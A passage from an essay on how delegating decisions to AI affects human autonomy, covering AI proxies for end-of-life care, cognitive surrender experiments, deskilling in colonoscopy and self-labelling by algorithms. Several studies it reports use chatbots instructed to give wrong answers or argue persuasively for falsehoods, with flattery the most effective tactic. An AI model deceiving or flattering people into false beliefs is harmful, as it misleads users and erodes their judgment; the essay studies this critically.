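John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a person should not be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all future use of it. Such a contract can be voluntary and fully informed, so it would satisfy Prunkl's formula, but it fails the requirements that a delegation be limited and revocable. Dworkin accepted that someone could autonomously want to be a slave. This is plausible if he means the choice itself, but it doesn't follow that the person has much autonomy afterwards. Defenders of premise 1 are right that, in milder cases too, an autonomous decision to delegate can lead to a less autonomous life.

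A Ulysses contract is a harder case. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until the ship had passed. Some psychiatric patients sign similar instructions while they are well, asking doctors to treat them in a future episode even if they refuse. Mara could tell her agent to block all sales for two weeks after a market crash, with no way for her to revoke the instruction during that time. Yet the arrangement seems to strengthen her control over her life. Dworkin drew this lesson from Ulysses, who regarded the pull of the Sirens as alien to him.

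The revocability condition should therefore allow a person to bind herself for a short period in which she expects to judge badly, provided she can undo the arrangement before and after it. Someone also has to decide when the period begins. If Mara's agent could decide that she was panicking, it could treat any disagreement as panic, so a date or price she set in advance would be safer.

### An agent that speaks for a patient

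An unconscious patient can't take back a decision she has handed over or judge the result, and she may never recover the ability. In advance care planning, which is meant for this situation, people state while they are well which treatments they would want later, and often name a relative to speak for them. Relatives misstate the patient's wishes in about a third of cases, according to research cited in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026).

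Sim and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could take on this role. They held four workshops in Singapore with 15 people aged 40 or over, all of whom could still decide for themselves. Most had experience of life-limiting illness, their own or a relative's, and six could not name anyone they would trust to speak for them. Participants entered the activities and goals of care that mattered to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five hypothetical scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in conflict. For each, they first recorded whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, then gave a recommendation with reasons, and participants said whether they agreed and what it should consider next time.

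Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. In nine of those 65, however, the participant had just chosen the opposite of what the agent recommended, then changed their mind. The agent matched participants' prior choices in only 56 cases, about 75%. The lower figure is the relevant one for a proxy, because an unconscious patient cannot be persuaded. In 13 of the 19 mismatches, the agent recommended resuscitation that the participant had declined.

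Even the figure of 56 matches may overstate how well the agent predicted individual choices. Choosing resuscitation for everyone in the first two scenarios and for no one in the last three would have matched 53 of the participants' recorded choices. That rule was devised with hindsight, but its result suggests that much of the agreement came from the scenarios. Sim and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified scenarios may have steered people's answers. The comparison with relatives is also inexact, because the agent had received each person's preferences minutes earlier.

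Nine of the 15 participants changed at least one of their stated preferences within a single session. The agent may have helped them see what they really wanted, and one participant said that it gave her words for what she was feeling. Its fluent reasons may instead have swayed people on a question they found hard, and the study can't separate the two explanations. Either way, their preferences were unsettled. A wish recorded at 45 may also no longer hold at 70. One woman in her fifties said that she could let go more easily now that her children were grown.

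Participants imagined four roles for such an agent: helping people work out their wishes, teaching them about the decisions, acting as a legal proxy, and acting as a proxy whose decisions a human must approve. Some wanted it to defend their wishes against their own families. One man recalled that his mother had asked for a quiet death, but in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor the wrong thing. Another participant agreed with the agent in four of five scenarios but still said that "the bot cannot make" a decision about life support.

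An agent of this kind can meet the four conditions only while its user can still correct it. After that, someone else must be able to overrule it, and the people who most need the agent may have nobody suitable to do this. For them the alternative is a doctor or an official who doesn't know them, so an agent that is right three times in four might still serve their autonomy better. Sim and colleagues favour a middle role, in which the agent acts as an advocate that presents the patient's recorded values but doesn't make the final decision.

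### The argument from accumulation

All of these conditions apply to one delegation at a time. Suppose that Mara also lets AI agents plan her meals, answer routine messages, choose her insurance and arrange her holidays. Each delegation meets the conditions. After a hundred of them, she may have few decisions left to make about her own life, although she never handed over one she would miss. She also never consented to the total, because she agreed to each small delegation separately.

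Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, make a similar argument about chatbots that present themselves as caring companions. They argue that the harm develops over the course of a relationship rather than in any single reply, and one risk they describe is that decisions gradually "migrate to the system". Their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't establish how often this happens. An expert in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues imagined the same process across a whole society, where people hand more and more decisions to tools from the same two companies and the owners gain an influence that no individual user meant to give them.

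The number of decisions a person makes is a poor measure of her autonomy, though. Someone who delegates to a hundred agents may use the time she saves to finally write her novel, and rich people have long had staff to run their households without seeming less autonomous than their neighbours. Whether Mara has lost any autonomy depends on which decisions she still makes, and above all on whether she still makes those that fall under Raz's exception.

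The accumulation argument is stronger when it concerns the conditions, because a person may be able to meet them for each delegation but not for all of them together. A person can easily check one agent for ten minutes a month, but checking a hundred would take nearly 17 hours, and few people would do it. Similarly, Mara could go back to cooking or to managing her own savings, but she couldn't take back everything in the same month. The conditions therefore have to apply to her delegations as a whole.

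### Which losses matter, and what design can do

Buijsman and colleagues assess autonomy separately in each domain of skill, such as diagnosis or investing. They accept that some losses are harmless. For example, a programmer who can no longer write code unaided may have lost nothing important if she now produces better software with an AI assistant. They worry more about people losing control over their decisions and values, and describe three ways this can happen to people who use AI for advice.

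AI systems rarely signal when they are failing. A damaged shovel looks and feels wrong, and radiologists learn to recognize a spoiled scan, but a bad recommendation usually looks like a good one, so users can't tell when to stop relying on the system and think for themselves. Skills also fade with disuse. In one study that Buijsman and colleagues cite, financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers and their own tasks as they relied more on AI.

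Finally, people's values can shift without their noticing. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people used a biased AI assistant to write about whether social media is good for society. Their own opinions moved toward the side the assistant favored. Only 10% detected the bias when it matched their view, and 30% when it did not. Buijsman and colleagues infer that such shifts could add up over years, although the studies they cite are mostly short. They consider this the most serious of the three, because people can often relearn a skill but may not see a change in their values as something to repair.

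Buijsman and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the way people work with it. A system can warn its user when a case is unlike the data it learned from. They expect such warnings to work better than current methods of explaining AI outputs, which have shown little benefit in tests, but they concede that evidence for this is still missing. They also recommend giving people tasks of their own instead of having them correct the machine. In one breast-screening trial, a radiologist and an AI system read the scans independently, and either could refer a patient for further tests. Detection improved, and the radiologist kept practising the full skill of reading scans. Where people and AI have to share a task, regular training can help people maintain their skills.

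Mara could do something similar by working out her own allocation every January before she looks at the agent's. She couldn't do this for a hundred agents, so she would have to choose which skills to keep.

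## What relying on AI answers does to people's reasoning

When Mara works out her own allocation in January, she can compare it with the agent's. For the rest of the year she sees the agent's choice first and may never form a view of her own. Psychologists have recently measured how such reliance affects people's answers and their confidence in them. Medical researchers have checked whether specialists get worse at a task they share with an AI system.

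### Offloading, surrender, automation bias and deskilling

Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to a tool while still judging the result. Mara offloads when she uses a calculator to work out the monthly payment on a mortgage. She still decides whether she can afford the payment, and she would notice if it were ten times too high. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), a paper on software teams, gives the spell-checker as another example.

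*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer without forming one's own view to check it against. Mara surrenders if she asks a chatbot whether to fix her interest rate for ten years and simply does what it recommends. If she asked it for the arguments on both sides and then made up her mind, she would be offloading rather than surrendering. People can surrender deliberately, and Shaw and Nave accept that this is sometimes sensible, because the system may be more reliable than the person.

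Automation bias is the tendency to favor a machine's output over contrary evidence. A loan officer shows it when he follows a model's score despite having a payslip that proves the model used an outdated income. Researchers also use the term for overlooking a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Surrender doesn't require contrary evidence, and a person can surrender to a correct answer.

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through disuse. The loan officer has been deskilled if, when the model breaks down after three years, he assesses applications worse than he did before the bank installed it. Nobody can observe this while the model is running. Offloading could cause deskilling as easily as surrender, because the person stops practicing in both cases.

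### Chatbots that were wrong on purpose

Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly and the right one takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

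In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone, and 238 had a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. Participants could ignore the chatbot, and they typed in the final answers themselves. They consulted it on slightly over half of the puzzles.

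People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People who had a chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they never opened it. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Confidence was not noticeably lower among those whose chatbot was wrong more often.

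The second experiment, with 485 people, tested time pressure. Without the chatbot, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy on puzzles from 46.9% with unlimited time to 32.6%. Under the same limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% right when it was correct and 12.1% when it was wrong.

The third experiment had 450 people. About half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. The table shows the share of right answers in the first and third experiments.

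| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot correct | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, without rewards and feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Among people who consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer, rewards and feedback raised the share who rejected the answer from 20.0% to 42.3%. Shaw and Nave take this as evidence that surrender can be reduced but not eliminated. The results in the table may be less encouraging, because rewarded participants did better at everything, including the puzzle they solved alone. They still scored about 19 percentage points lower with a wrong chatbot than alone, compared with about 12 points lower for the unrewarded group. That difference could be due to chance, because each participant solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, but there is no sign that rewards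 and feedback made access to a faulty chatbot less harmful.

Participants followed wrong AI answers more often if they trusted AI more, and less often if they enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher on a short intelligence test.

### What the figures of 73% and 80% measure

Press accounts of these experiments give two figures for how often people accepted wrong answers. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Shaw's figure of about 80%. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (Kyle Orland, Ars Technica) gives 73.2%.

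Both figures are correct, and both cover only the puzzles on which a participant consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. The higher figure, 79.8%, comes from the first experiment alone. The lower one, 73.2%, pools all three experiments, including the people who had rewards and feedback. In the other 26.8% of pooled cases, participants rejected the chatbot's answer and then got the puzzle right (19.7% of all pooled cases) or wrong (7.1%). The Ars Technica article says that people accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% "of the time", but omits that this covers only the puzzles on which they consulted the chatbot. In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles where it would give a wrong answer, so they accepted a wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles.

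Even 42% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were mistakes that people tend to make on these puzzles anyway. People working alone got 54% wrong, so many of those who "accepted" a wrong answer would have made the same mistake unaided. A better measure is the fall in accuracy, which was 14.3 points across all puzzles. If the chatbot affected only the people who opened it, the fall was roughly 27 points on the puzzles where they did. By the same calculation, a correct chatbot raised accuracy by about 46 points.

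Shaw and Nave's method of classifying these cases also has a problem. They count a participant as surrendering whenever she consults the chatbot and gives its wrong answer, even if she had already reasoned her way to ten cents and opened the chatbot to check. They count her as offloading if she rejects the wrong answer and gets the puzzle right, even if the chatbot contributed nothing. The experiments show that people's answers depended heavily on the chatbot's, but not whether people had already formed a view of their own. Shaw and Nave could have found this out by asking for an answer before offering help.

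### Whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) first had participants answer 30 hard questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two options, and say how confident they were. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, and could change their minds afterwards. The model always argued for the right answer with one group, always for the wrong answer with another, and for each half the time with a third.

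In a study by Jones and colleagues, participants who learned the right answer after each conversation trusted the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. When participants weren't told the answer, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%, rates the researchers treat as equally persuasive. So people can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but these participants did so from being told the right answers, not from judging its arguments. A model arguing for the truth had an advantage only when participants were already very confident of their position. Flattery was the tactic most often associated with successful persuasion.

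This result also helps to explain Shaw and Nave's third experiment. That experiment combined money with feedback, so it doesn't show which of the two made people more careful, but feedback alone evidently has a large effect. Jones and colleagues also found that people trusted language models more than human advisers, 83% of the time compared with 65%, in an experiment where everyone received feedback.

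Participants had only five conversations of up to five minutes each, and people who use an assistant for a year may learn its weaknesses. But for many of the decisions they want advice on, people get poor feedback or none. If Mara fixes her interest rate for ten years, she will find out what rates did, but she won't be able to tell from a good outcome whether the advice was good or lucky.

### Willingness to say "I don't know"

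*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments, with 3,132 people, that tested whether access to AI changes how often people decline to answer when they don't know. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Little text online describes such details, and the model used, Step 3.5 Flash, answered almost every question wrongly. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

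In the first four experiments, participants chose whether to ask the AI. In the fifth, which Marcoccia and colleagues number Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Some groups earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Study | Money at stake | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, AI available |
|---|---|---|---|
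| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes, with a reminder at every question | 41% | 8% |
| 4, AI answer shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4, AI answer shown automatically | Yes, with a reminder at every question | 39% | 7% |

The effect is large and appears in every study. When no money was at stake in Studies 2 to 4, people with AI also got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In Study 2, people with AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without it. Even without AI, fewer people declined to answer in Study 2, possibly because being asked to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess.

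In Study 3, financial incentives made people somewhat more careful. They asked the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, their accuracy with AI rose from 11% to 16%, and more of them declined to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the incentives would have less effect on declining when AI was available, but the increase was about the same with and without it. The increase was also small compared with the money people could have saved by being more cautious. Based on the Study 3 averages, a person with AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions under the payment rule, and a person without it lost about 3 cents.

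Marcoccia and colleagues are too quick to conclude from the wrong advice that the results can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool, since participants had no way of knowing that the tool was unreliable. If a friend who had just watched the film told you the color of the uniform, you would stop saying "I don't know", and nobody would think your judgment had failed. Asking an AI system about a film is much the same, and several newer models answered most of these questions correctly. The experiments also didn't test whether people decline to answer as rarely when the AI is usually right.

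People who used the AI got a third as many questions right as people without it. If they had used it only to fill gaps in their knowledge, they would have got at least as many right, so some of them must have given up a right answer, or one they could have reached, for the AI's wrong one. This goes against a well-known pattern in research on advice, in which people give other people's opinions too little weight.

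### What workers and students report

Puzzles and film questions are unlike most people's work, and a few cents gives people little reason to think hard. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who use generative AI in office and professional work about tasks they had done with it. Participants described 936 examples and reported whether they had thought critically about each, and whether the AI had made that thinking take more or less effort.

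People using AI reported less critical thinking on tasks where they had more confidence in the AI, and more on tasks where they had more confidence in themselves. Many found that thinking critically took less effort with AI. They spent less time producing material and more time checking it, fitting it to the purpose and overseeing the task. They checked answers to improve their work, avoid bad outcomes or develop their own skills. Reasons for not checking included time pressure and not knowing how to improve an answer in an unfamiliar field, where they would also be least likely to spot an error.

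These are correlations measured at one point in time. People may be confident in an AI system because it does the task well, in which case checking less is reasonable. Less effort also doesn't necessarily mean less thought. Lee and colleagues point out that someone who uses an AI text unedited may have judged it carefully first.

A bigger difficulty is that people can only report that they aren't thinking if they notice it. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) used surveys and focus groups to study software engineering students. In the surveys, almost all the students reported that AI had helped them and their teams reach their goals or save time. In the focus groups, students talked about surrendering their judgment and feeling emotionally disconnected from their work. The researchers concluded that surveys, and closed questions in particular, were unsuitable for detecting surrender.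 Lee and colleagues' figures may therefore be too low, although a study of a single course is weak evidence for that.

### Whether specialists lose skill

To detect deskilling, researchers have to see how people perform without AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, did this at four centers in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021 the centers introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. It switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors then did some examinations with it and some without.

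The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI system was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI, or 22.4%. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and the association with the AI system's introduction remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

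A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians, and lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possibilities. The doctors may also have been busier or more tired in the second period, since the study's figures show they did 1,382 eligible colonoscopies, including those done with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination did not change.

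Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had built over an average of almost 28 years. They may have kept the skill but looked less carefully on days without AI because they had got used to waiting for it to mark something. That would be no better for patients, but it would be easier to fix than a lost skill.

A Norwegian trial fits this explanation. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had an AI system, while they used one, and after the researchers took it away. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Among the six experienced doctors, the share hardly changed, from 28.3% before AI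 to 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before.

This null result makes a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, though a smaller one is possible. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% after adjustment. In Norway, the confidence intervals for the change from before to after extend only to a fall of 21% for the less experienced doctors and 24% for the experienced ones. The comparison is imperfect because the Norwegian trial counted polyps by size instead of confirming adenomas in a laboratory. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that any deskilling may disappear once people stop using it. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have come to depend on a system that didn't help them find more polyps.

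Longer studies are rare. In one by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' unassisted detection did not decline over about three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, calls this "a reassuring signal". But doctors also gain experience in three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

The concern is different for people who are still learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced the time students spent on math problems and the knowledge they retained, while calculators and spreadsheets did not have the same effect. The paper attributes the difference to surrender, since a calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the reasoning to the student. That is plausible, but students who spend less time on problems would probably learn less however they used the time they saved. A student who never learns to set up an equation hasn't, strictly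 speaking, been deskilled, but she is worse off than the Polish doctors because she has no earlier skill to recover.

### Losing accuracy and losing autonomy

Whether an answer is correct doesn't show whether someone reached it autonomously. Someone who reasons her way to the wrong answer in the bat-and-ball problem, ten cents, has still used her own judgment, while someone who copies the right answer, five cents, from a chatbot hasn't judged anything. If the fall in accuracy from 46% to 31.5% in Shaw and Nave's first experiment showed a loss of autonomy, the rise to 71% would have to show a gain, but copying correct answers doesn't make anyone more autonomous.

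Participants barely distinguished good advice from bad. Those who consulted the chatbot followed it 93% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong, so their own judgment made little difference to whether they followed it. But few people care about the price of an imaginary ball, so they lose little or no autonomy by deferring on it. The same goes for Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions. Their participants could also be more careful when money was at stake, so they had kept at least some of the ability to judge for themselves. They had mostly not bothered to use it, which is a choice an autonomous person may well make.

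The findings on confidence and feedback are more serious, because delegation preserves autonomy only if the person can still judge the results. Jones and colleagues' participants could not do this without an answer key, even though they had formed their own view first and could argue with the model. In Marcoccia and colleagues' second study, people with AI were highly confident but got only about one question in ten right. Some may have been rating their confidence in the AI rather than in their own knowledge, and the scale doesn't separate the two. Either way, someone that confident sees no reason to take a decision back from the AI. If this carries over to decisions about savings or medical treatment, people lose autonomy as well as accuracy.

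The Polish result is mainly about accuracy, and the harm falls on patients whose adenomas go unnoticed. A doctor would lose autonomy if she wanted to work without the machine and no longer could, but doctors with a detection rate of 22% instead of 28% can still work without it. The math students could lose more autonomy, because someone who can't follow a calculation has to take other people's word for what a loan will cost her, for the rest of her life if she never learns.

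People may also be less willing to defer on matters they care about. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers replied to each. One recommended the option that the participant's values favored without appealing to those values, one appealed to those values but recommended the opposite, and one appealed to those values and recommended the option they favored. When choosing which adviser to ask, participants most often (40%) picked the one that shared their values but disagreed with their decision. For new tasks, they declined to consult any adviser in 12% of choices and declined to let any adviser act on their behalf in 38%. These choices were hypothetical, and people who say they wouldn't let an AI system act for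 them may still do so when they are busy.

Park and colleagues' design also exposes a weakness in studies that only count how often people agree with an AI system. Suppose Mara cares about spending time with her sick father, but turns down a promotion because a chatbot tells her that staying in her current job will leave her free for a bigger one later. A researcher comparing her decision with her values would record a match, even though she acted on the chatbot's reason rather than her own.

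## How AI systems change the way people understand themselves

A chatbot can give Mara a description of herself, as well as a reason that isn't hers. It might tell her that she has always put security first, or her savings agent's monthly summary might call her a cautious investor. She may accept this as readily as Shaw and Nave's participants accepted a wrong answer to a puzzle, but unlike the puzzle, the description has no fixed correct answer to check it against. Whether she is cautious depends partly on what she does next, which may depend on what she has just read.

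The philosophical theory of technological mediation holds that the technologies people use help shape how they perceive, act and judge. If the theory is right, the idea of a self that AI could distort needs rethinking.

### From Ihde's instruments to Verbeek's ultrasound

The philosopher Don Ihde started from phenomenology, a school that studies how people experience the world. Its founders hoped to get back to "the things themselves". Ihde kept their idea that experience is always directed at something, but observed that a device, such as a pair of glasses, a phone or a car, usually stands between people and the world. Often people can't compare what the device shows with an unaided view. A radio telescope, for example, picks up radiation that no eye can see and turns it into something astronomers can read. Ihde calls this a hermeneutic relation, because people have to interpret what the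 device shows.

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek holds that the relation between a person and an object helps to make both of them what they are, so neither is finished beforehand. His best-known example is the pregnancy scan, which Verbeek (2008) analyzes in detail in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*.

An ultrasound scan presents the fetus as a person. It shows the fetus at about the size of a newborn baby and apparently separate from its mother's body. It may also reveal the sex, so the parents can choose a name, and the first print often goes into the baby album. The scan also presents the fetus as a possible patient, because the thickness of a fold at the neck indicates the risk of Down's syndrome. It changes the parents too, because once a scan can find a defect while abortion is still legal, they have to decide what they would do about one.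 Declining the scan is also a decision, and a couple who want only the due date may still find themselves studying the practitioner's face for signs of a problem.

Verbeek argues that the scan may lead to an abortion by revealing a defect, or prevent one by strengthening the parents' attachment, but he doesn't claim that it dictates what they decide. His evidence on parents' decisions is thin, mainly a report that the Dutch scan at 20 weeks appeared to increase abortions for milder defects such as a cleft lip. But his main point, that parents now face a decision they never asked for, doesn't depend on that evidence.

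### When a system describes its user

Mara's savings agent takes similar steps when it calls her cautious. It translates a year of trades into one word and leaves out the circumstances. Perhaps she sold shares in March because her father fell ill, but the record shows only a sale during a dip. The word also gives her a new choice about whether to stay cautious.

The agent's case is more worrying because Mara can read the agent's summary of her, while a fetus can't read its own scan. She reads that she is cautious and buys bonds because that is what cautious people do, and the agent records the purchase as further evidence of caution. Her belief in the agent's initial guess can make it accurate.

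How far Mara should trust an AI system's description of her depends on what it describes. A model trained on data from thousands of savers may well predict better than she can whether she will keep up her monthly payments. A wristband that infers stress from her pulse might detect stress she had missed, though climbing stairs also raises her pulse. Her claim to the final say is strongest when the description is about what she wants, because on most accounts of autonomy, what she would endorse on reflection matters.

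Even a good forecast can't replace a decision. If a model estimates that someone has a 30% chance of sticking to her savings plan, she learns something about people with records like hers. She still has to decide whether to stick to the plan, and if she treats the 30% as the answer, she is not making that decision herself.

### Whether there is an untouched self to protect

Mediation theory suggests an argument against worrying about authenticity at all:

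1. Technologies always shape how people understand themselves.
2. So nobody has an untouched self to protect.
3. So fears that AI makes people less authentic are misplaced.

The first claim is plausible if it covers mirrors, diaries and bathroom scales as well as software. The second follows if "untouched" means free of any technology's influence. The third follows only if authenticity requires an untouched self, and the main accounts of autonomy don't include that requirement. Christman, for example, allows any influence that wouldn't leave a person feeling alienated from her desires on reflection.

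*Technology design as experimental ethics* (Verbeek, 2013) compares being against technology with being against gravity or language. The comparison with language helps show why the last step fails. People can't think much without a language they learned from others, but others can still use it to lie to them. Verbeek doesn't take that step himself. He writes that some relations between people and technologies are better than others, and that people can still reject a technology.

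Verbeek also holds that technologies shape the frameworks people use to criticize them, so nobody can judge a technology from outside its influence. If the agent has taught Mara to think of her character in terms of appetite for risk, she will use those terms when she reflects on how it has influenced her, and she may find nothing to object to. The agent would then pass Christman's test because it had shaped the terms Mara used to apply it.

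Mara needs a second view of herself that doesn't come from the agent, such as her sister's opinion or a diary she kept before she had the agent. That view doesn't have to be free of all technological influence. Other technologies have shaped her sister's opinion and the diary, but this product, with its commercial purpose, has not. The concern about authenticity therefore still holds, and it is greatest when one system supplies both a person's description of herself and the standards by which she checks it.

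### Freedom as a way of relating to influences

Verbeek draws his own answer from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, whose last books were about sexual ethics in ancient Greece and Rome. Foucault describes the ancients as working deliberately on their passions to become a certain kind of person, rather than denying those passions or relying mainly on prohibitions. Verbeek thinks people can treat technology in the same way. He sees freedom in how a person relates to the things that shape her. *The Care of Our Hybrid Selves* likewise holds that a free person copes with technology's influences and doesn't need to escape them.

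Expectant parents can do this in several ways. Verbeek suggests that they might use the scan only to date the pregnancy, or they might learn the risk of a defect so they can prepare but refuse the follow-up test, which can cause a miscarriage. They might also explicitly choose to have every test, or have none. Mara could write a few sentences about her year before opening the agent's summary, or switch the labels off.

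Verbeek offers this as an alternative to autonomy, but it is closer to some accounts of autonomy than he suggests. Dworkin's later view also requires only that a person be able to question her desires. Verbeek usefully adds that she has to practice this questioning in how she uses things, because thinking about it once won't be enough.

Some philosophers who share Verbeek's starting point criticize his theory. *The Uses of Reason in Times of Technical Mediation* objects that his account, and to a lesser degree Bruno Latour's, tends to reassure people about current developments, and that both present mediation as an answer to ethics when it should be treated as a problem. Kudina (2023), in *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology*, thinks this school has paid too much attention to devices and too little to the particular people who use them, with their own concerns and culture.

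Critics influenced by Marx emphasize power. Foucault also wrote about "technologies of power", which direct people's conduct towards ends that others have set, but this part of his work is easy to overlook in discussions of self-improvement. With AI, it matters a great deal who owns the system. A hospital gains little from whether parents see a fetus as a person, but the company that makes the savings agent may earn more if Mara comes to see herself as a bold investor. The company can also change the labels for two million customers overnight.

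Verbeek's options are also meant for people who use a technology. Mara isn't using the bank's model when it classifies her as high risk, so she can't choose to use it differently. Verbeek could reply that designers should also take mediation into account, and he does want ethicists to work with them. But then Mara's freedom depends on people she didn't choose, and it matters who they answer to.

### Regarding oneself as entitled to decide

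A person can have good options and values of her own and still think that it isn't her place to decide. Mackenzie's account of autonomy also requires people to regard themselves as entitled to decide, which she calls self-authorization. It has three conditions: the person sees herself as accountable for what she does, she has attitudes such as self-respect and self-esteem, and other people recognize her as able to decide for herself.

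Writers on medical algorithms worry about a "computer knows best" attitude, which could weaken each of these. If Mara can say only that the agent advised a sale, she is no longer answering for it, and frequent corrections from the agent may erode her self-esteem. A loan officer who tells her that the system knows her finances better than she does denies her the recognition that Mackenzie thinks she needs.

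People with this attitude can also be right that the system is more accurate than they are. A patient may trust her doctor's or a diagnostic program's assessment of her illness far more than her own and still think that the choice of treatment is hers. The harm comes from moving from "it predicts better than I do" to "I have no business deciding". People may make this move gradually, because the two beliefs lead to the same behavior in everyday choices. They lead to different behavior when Mara disagrees with the agent about something that matters to her.

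### Advertisements as labels

People can adopt a description of themselves that is only implied. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) tested this in four studies of online advertising. Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes one of them, with 188 college students. The students spent ten minutes online, then all saw the same ad for an invented restaurant, which promised "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the ad was based on their browsing and others that it was based on facts such as their age and gender. They gave the rest no explanation.

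Students who thought their browsing had prompted the ad were more likely than the others to say the ad suggested that they had sophisticated tastes in food. They were also more likely to say they would buy a discount coupon for the restaurant. Being targeted by age and gender made no difference to interest in the coupon. The ad never varied, so the students' belief that someone had drawn a conclusion from their behavior seems to have caused the difference.

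The researchers write in The Conversation that participants not only thought an ad implied something about them but also felt more sophisticated, or "greener" after an ad for an environmentally friendly product. According to Ohio State University, people who saw the green ad were more likely to donate to an environmental cause. The Conversation reports only that they were more interested in donating, which is the safer claim to rely on.

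Ads for outdoor products did not change the self-image of people with no interest in the outdoors. An ad may make an occasional hiker feel more rugged, but it apparently can't make just anyone see themselves as a hiker. People may also help to make a label plausible. *Adding Insult to Algorithm* (Petro, 2020) cites interviews in which people saw the interests that an advertising system had wrongly inferred about them, and many looked for reasons why the system might be right.

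Petro tested unflattering ads, such as those for weight loss or wrinkle cream, in an experiment with 120 people split into five groups. She found some support for the idea that personalized versions temporarily shift how people see themselves. She had expected this to happen because such ads make people feel observed, but the data didn't support that explanation. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed or exaggerated a modest effect.

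These findings complicate efforts to protect autonomy through disclosure. In the restaurant study, the ad worked as a label only because students believed it was based on their behavior. Summers and his co-authors suggest that the small icon the industry uses to mark targeted ads may strengthen this effect. Telling Mara "we chose this fund because you are cautious" would be more honest than saying nothing, but it might also do more to make her cautious.

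### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

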